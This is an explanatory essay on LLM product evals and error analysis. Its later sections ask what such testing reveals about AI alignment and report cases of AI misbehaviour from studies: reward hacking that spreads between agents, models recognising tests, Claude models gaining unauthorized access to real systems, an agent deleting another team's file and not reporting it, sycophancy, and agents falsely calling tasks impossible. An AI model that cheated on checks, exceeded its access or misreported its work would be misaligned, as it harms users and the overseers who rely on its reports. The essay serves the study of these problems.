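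His advice had already begun to change. That same month, he and Shankar released their instructions for coding agents, which now include one called Error Discovery. With this tool, described in *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026), a person reads traces and writes notes in a small review app. As the notes come in, an agent updates the list of failure modes, checks earlier traces for each new pattern, and uses the person's labels so far to choose which traces to show next. Husain calls error analysis the most human-intensive part of evals and says the tool removes much of the friction.

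By September, the rule in *AI Evals* was to read 30 traces by hand, then have an agent search and a person check its findings. At three minutes a trace, reading by hand takes 1.5 hours instead of five, plus the time to check what the agent finds. Husain and Shankar still insist that a human do the first reading. In their example, users keep complaining of "lag". An LLM might file these complaints under general performance issues, and the team would never learn that slow replies were a recurring problem.

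The new rule is an improvement, and it shows that Husain's older argument was too strong. People may need to see outputs to work out what they want, but they don't have to find every bad output themselves, because an agent can find candidates for them to judge. *AI Evals* now gives a better reason for starting by hand, which is that an agent's early guesses can bias the person reviewing the outputs. The guide gives no evidence that 30 is the right number, and a product with many kinds of users may well need more.

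Husain has also tried to measure how well automation works. In July 2026 his firm, Parlance Labs, published *Do Automated Evals Work?*, which compared the results of automated eval systems with human labels on 100 traces. In September he linked to the study when he wrote that Anthropic's new tool had found issues that other automated approaches could not. This is the right kind of comparison, but 100 traces are too few to rank such systems precisely. If five of them contain a particular failure, catching one more or one fewer changes a system's detection rate for that failure by 20 percentage points. Using human labels as the standard also favors the humans, unless someone checks whether a system's apparent false alarms were real problems that the labelers missed.

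Husain and the engineer Isaac Flath tried the Anthropic tool on the leasing conversations in a livestream. Before they had read any conversations, it suggested several possible failures and asked them to pick one to test for. They took the recommended option, the rules for transferring calls, because they thought most users would. The tool then asked them to skim long conversations in a text file and report wrong labels in a separate chat. Later it asked whether they would have scored any case differently, but they couldn't tell because it showed them only the total for each label. In the end they had it build a web app for reviewing the conversations.

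Yet the tool also found real problems in a single pass, including with handing callers to a human, formatting and the voice agent. This was one session with one kind of product, so it is weak evidence of how the tool would do elsewhere. Still, the praise is significant because it came from someone who had spent years warning against this approach. His main complaints were about the order of the steps and the review screen, which are easier to fix than a tool that can't recognize failures.

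Other companies are trying to automate even more. LangChain released a public test version of LangSmith Engine in May 2026. According to VentureBeat's *LangSmith Engine closes the agent debugging loop automatically*, it detects failures in a live product, traces them to their cause in the code, drafts a fix and guards against the problem returning, in one automated pass. That would save a team some of the work of understanding failures, which Husain and Shankar expect to take most of the effort. Such a system should do best with failures that any reader would recognize, such as a crash or a date in the wrong year. It should do less well when the product does what its makers intended but customers dislike it, because someone at the company then has to decide whether that is a failure.

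A team can test how far to trust an agent's reading of a batch of traces by having a person read 30 random ones that the agent did not flag. If 10% of the unflagged traces contained a failure, the chance of finding none in 30 would be about 4%. The check takes 1.5 hours at three minutes a trace, and the team could repeat it after changing the agent or the product. Finding no failures would not rule out rare ones, so a product that could seriously hurt someone would need a larger sample.

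## Does testing a product say anything about whether advanced AI is aligned?

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the aims its developers or users intend, including when it is highly capable and nobody is watching. Product tests provide some evidence of this, but much less than people might infer from a good pass rate. A leasing assistant that always books the right tour does one job well, with few tools and little chance to do harm. People who worry about advanced AI are mostly concerned with systems that could do serious damage and have aims their makers don't know about.

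Husain and Shankar don't present their method as a test of alignment. *AI Evals* covers only product evals, which they describe as capturing failures "that matter to users and the business". They predict that evals will still be useful in five to ten years, because someone will have to check that even perfect models are solving the right problem. Many alignment researchers would agree, but this isn't a claim that a product is safe once it passes its evals. The criticism therefore applies to what other people might infer from Husain's work. For example, a company might offer its product evals as proof that its AI can be trusted.

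### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose a team reads n independent traces and finds no failures of a certain kind. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np is about −ln(0.05), which is 3.0. This gives:

upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

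Finding no failures in 100 traces is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3%. Bounding the rate at one in a million would take about 3 million traces without a failure, or 150,000 hours of reading at three minutes each. A 3% bound is good enough for many product faults, since a wrong date does little harm and someone will probably complain about it. It is not good enough for actions that could do irreversible harm, especially if the model handles millions of requests a day.

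The formula also assumes that the reader recognizes every failure. If an automated monitor catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an LLM to look for AI models cheating in its tests, and checked the LLM against examples that people had found. Because the LLM could still miss cases, AISI described its results as lower bounds.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes failures that a small sample would almost certainly have missed. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. A random sample of 100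 transcripts would have had about a 0.2% chance of including any of the three. The scan missed some transcripts from tests with internet access, and one of those contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

The rate of four incidents in 481 million transcripts, about one in 120 million, is misleading because all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and in most of the other transcripts the model probably had no similar opportunity. A sample bounds the failure rate only under conditions like those in the sample.

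An AI agent can behave very differently under different conditions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did so if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that had only tested its agent working alone would have little idea how it would behave in a team.

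### When a model recognizes a test

A sample can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) covers six open-weight models from four families, with 7 billion to 49 billion parameters. It examines whether the models internally represent the difference between a test and ordinary use, whether they mention it, and whether it affects what they write. It also compares successive training stages of one family, Olmo3, to see how the distinction develops. All six models represented the difference in at least some of their layers, the successive steps of a model's computation.

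An internal distinction between tests and real situations means that evaluators can't assume a model is unable to tell them apart, but it doesn't show that the model behaves worse when it thinks a situation is real. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes as a limitation of its safety argument.

Husain wants teams to read traces from actual customers, which would probably expose a model that behaved well only in tests. If a team has no users and generates requests with an LLM, the traces are weaker evidence, because the model may detect that the requests are artificial. Even real traces show only how a model behaves in the situations customers put it in, and people looking for an apartment, for example, rarely give it a chance to do anything dangerous.

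### Whose judgment and whose interests?

An LLM judge's true positive and true negative rates measure how often it agrees with the domain expert, even when the expert is wrong. Suppose a lawyer misses one in five serious errors in long contract analyses. An LLM judge that always agreed with the lawyer would score 100% on both rates and miss the same errors.

Husain and Shankar offer a separate reading path for products whose outputs are so long or subjective that "Even a knowledgeable person has trouble deciding whether they're right." They advise splitting the work into parts that a person can check. This would help less with a system that planned better than its reviewers, because every step might look reasonable to someone who couldn't see where the plan was going. Some work is easy to check even when it is very hard to produce. For example, a computer can verify a formal proof that no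 expert could have found. But nobody knows how to put "this system has the aims we intended" into a form that a computer could verify.

The expert also usually works for the product's owner, whose interests may differ from the users'. A subscription company, for example, might count it as a success when a customer gives up trying to cancel. By the definition above, an assistant that wore customers down would be aligned with the company but not with its users, and the company's evals could score it highly for doing so.

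This kind of behavior is common enough for outsiders to measure. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety results that includes scores for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dark patterns (manipulating people into choices that don't serve them). Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on sycophancy and 30.7% on dark patterns.

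Husain's advice to note whatever looks wrong from the user's side reduces this risk. But the company still decides which of those problems to fix, and people who are affected by the product without using it have no say.

### Safety evaluators read transcripts too

These objections limit what anyone can conclude from product evals, but Husain's techniques are still relevant to safety, and government evaluators use very similar ones. In October 2025, AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* described 6,390 attempts at 71 cybersecurity tasks by agents based on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. Someone who saw only the pass rates might have concluded that these agents lacked the skill, which would be a dangerous mistake in a safety test because a model that could carry out a cyberattack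 but declined to would look harmless.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure similar to the one Husain teaches. The contributors come from AISI, its US counterpart CAISI, and the nonprofit evaluator METR, among others. They tell researchers to read transcripts by hand, decide what to look for, build an automated "scanner" and check it against human labels. They also note that people are often tempted to skip the reading.

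Their worked example starts with an unexpectedly low score on 40 cybersecurity tasks, each attempted ten times. They read some of the failures and saw the agent declining steps as "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals, so they wrote an LLM judge that sorted transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal. On 400 human-labeled samples, it chose the right category 99.0% of the time.

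While reviewing those results, they noticed agents that gave up and claimed the task was impossible, and they widened their definition of refusal to include this, which is a good example of criteria drift. They then checked the revised judge against the same validation set, which is weaker than the final test on untouched data that Husain and Shankar recommend. However, Dubois and colleagues want several human raters for subjective qualities, which is safer than Husain's single expert when a mistake could be serious.

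CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* notes that CAISI staff had already used such tools to find and fix cases of cheating in their own tests. None of this shows that Husain influenced the evaluators. Dubois and colleagues cite neither him nor Shankar, and both groups could have taken the approach from ordinary data science. There has been some contact in the other direction, as Husain published a post in 2025 about Inspect, the software behind many of AISI's tests of leading models, which AISI released as open source in May 2024.

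### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Product testing and alignment overlap most clearly when an AI agent cheats. In reward hacking, an agent passes a check or reaches a goal through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. Gray Swan classes this as a "loss of control" hazard, but a customer would call it bad work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent was asked to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report. Anyone doing error analysis would record that as a failure.

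Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These figures are averages across the scenarios, so they don't show where each model cheated, which a product team would need to know. A model could score 4% by cheating every time in one scenario and never in the other 24, or by cheating occasionally in all of them. The first model might be quite safe for a company that avoids that kind of task.

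How much product testing says about alignment depends on whether cheating on small tasks predicts worse behavior when more is at stake. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that it does, and there is some experimental support. In Vaid's experiments, when agents faced a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen any earlier work. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the tracker, mentions a stronger result: Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

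Bad results are therefore more informative than good ones. If a model cheats in most runs, it is not doing what its users intend, and its makers should worry about what else it has learned. The test is still useful when a model almost never cheats in the 25 scenarios, but that model could behave badly in a situation unlike any of them.

### From product test to training signal

Product evals can also change the models. Engineers on the Applied Evals team at OpenAI, where Husain works, according to his course page, connect their measurements to the company's training systems. A failure found in one customer's traces could therefore lead to better model behavior for every customer.

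A model trained to pass a test may learn to do so without doing what the test was meant to measure. When Vaid's agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. They were responding to instructions rather than training, but training that rewards a passing score gives a model a similar incentive. Husain and Shankar warn product teams against chasing high pass rates, and suggest that a team whose product passes every eval is probably not testing it hard enough. This warning is more important for a company that trains models, because a bad habit learned in training can appear in thousands of products.

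It also makes good alignment scores harder to interpret. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the models to game those benchmarks. She adds that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control.

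The difference from product testing is clearest in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic claims it is "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that it doesn't know about and that would affect their behavior in all contexts. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. Counting known failures could not establish this claim, because the claim is about misalignment that nobody has found.

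In October, METR published an outside review of the argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Without the transcripts, reviewers can check whether Anthropic's conclusions follow from the evidence it describes, but not whether it missed something. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

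A leasing company can reasonably launch an assistant that gets 5% of dates wrong, because it knows what the mistakes look like and can afford to correct them. Anthropic has to show that its models won't do something catastrophic that nobody has ever seen them do. It lists as a limitation that models' capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as the models grow, so an argument that holds for one model may not hold for the next.
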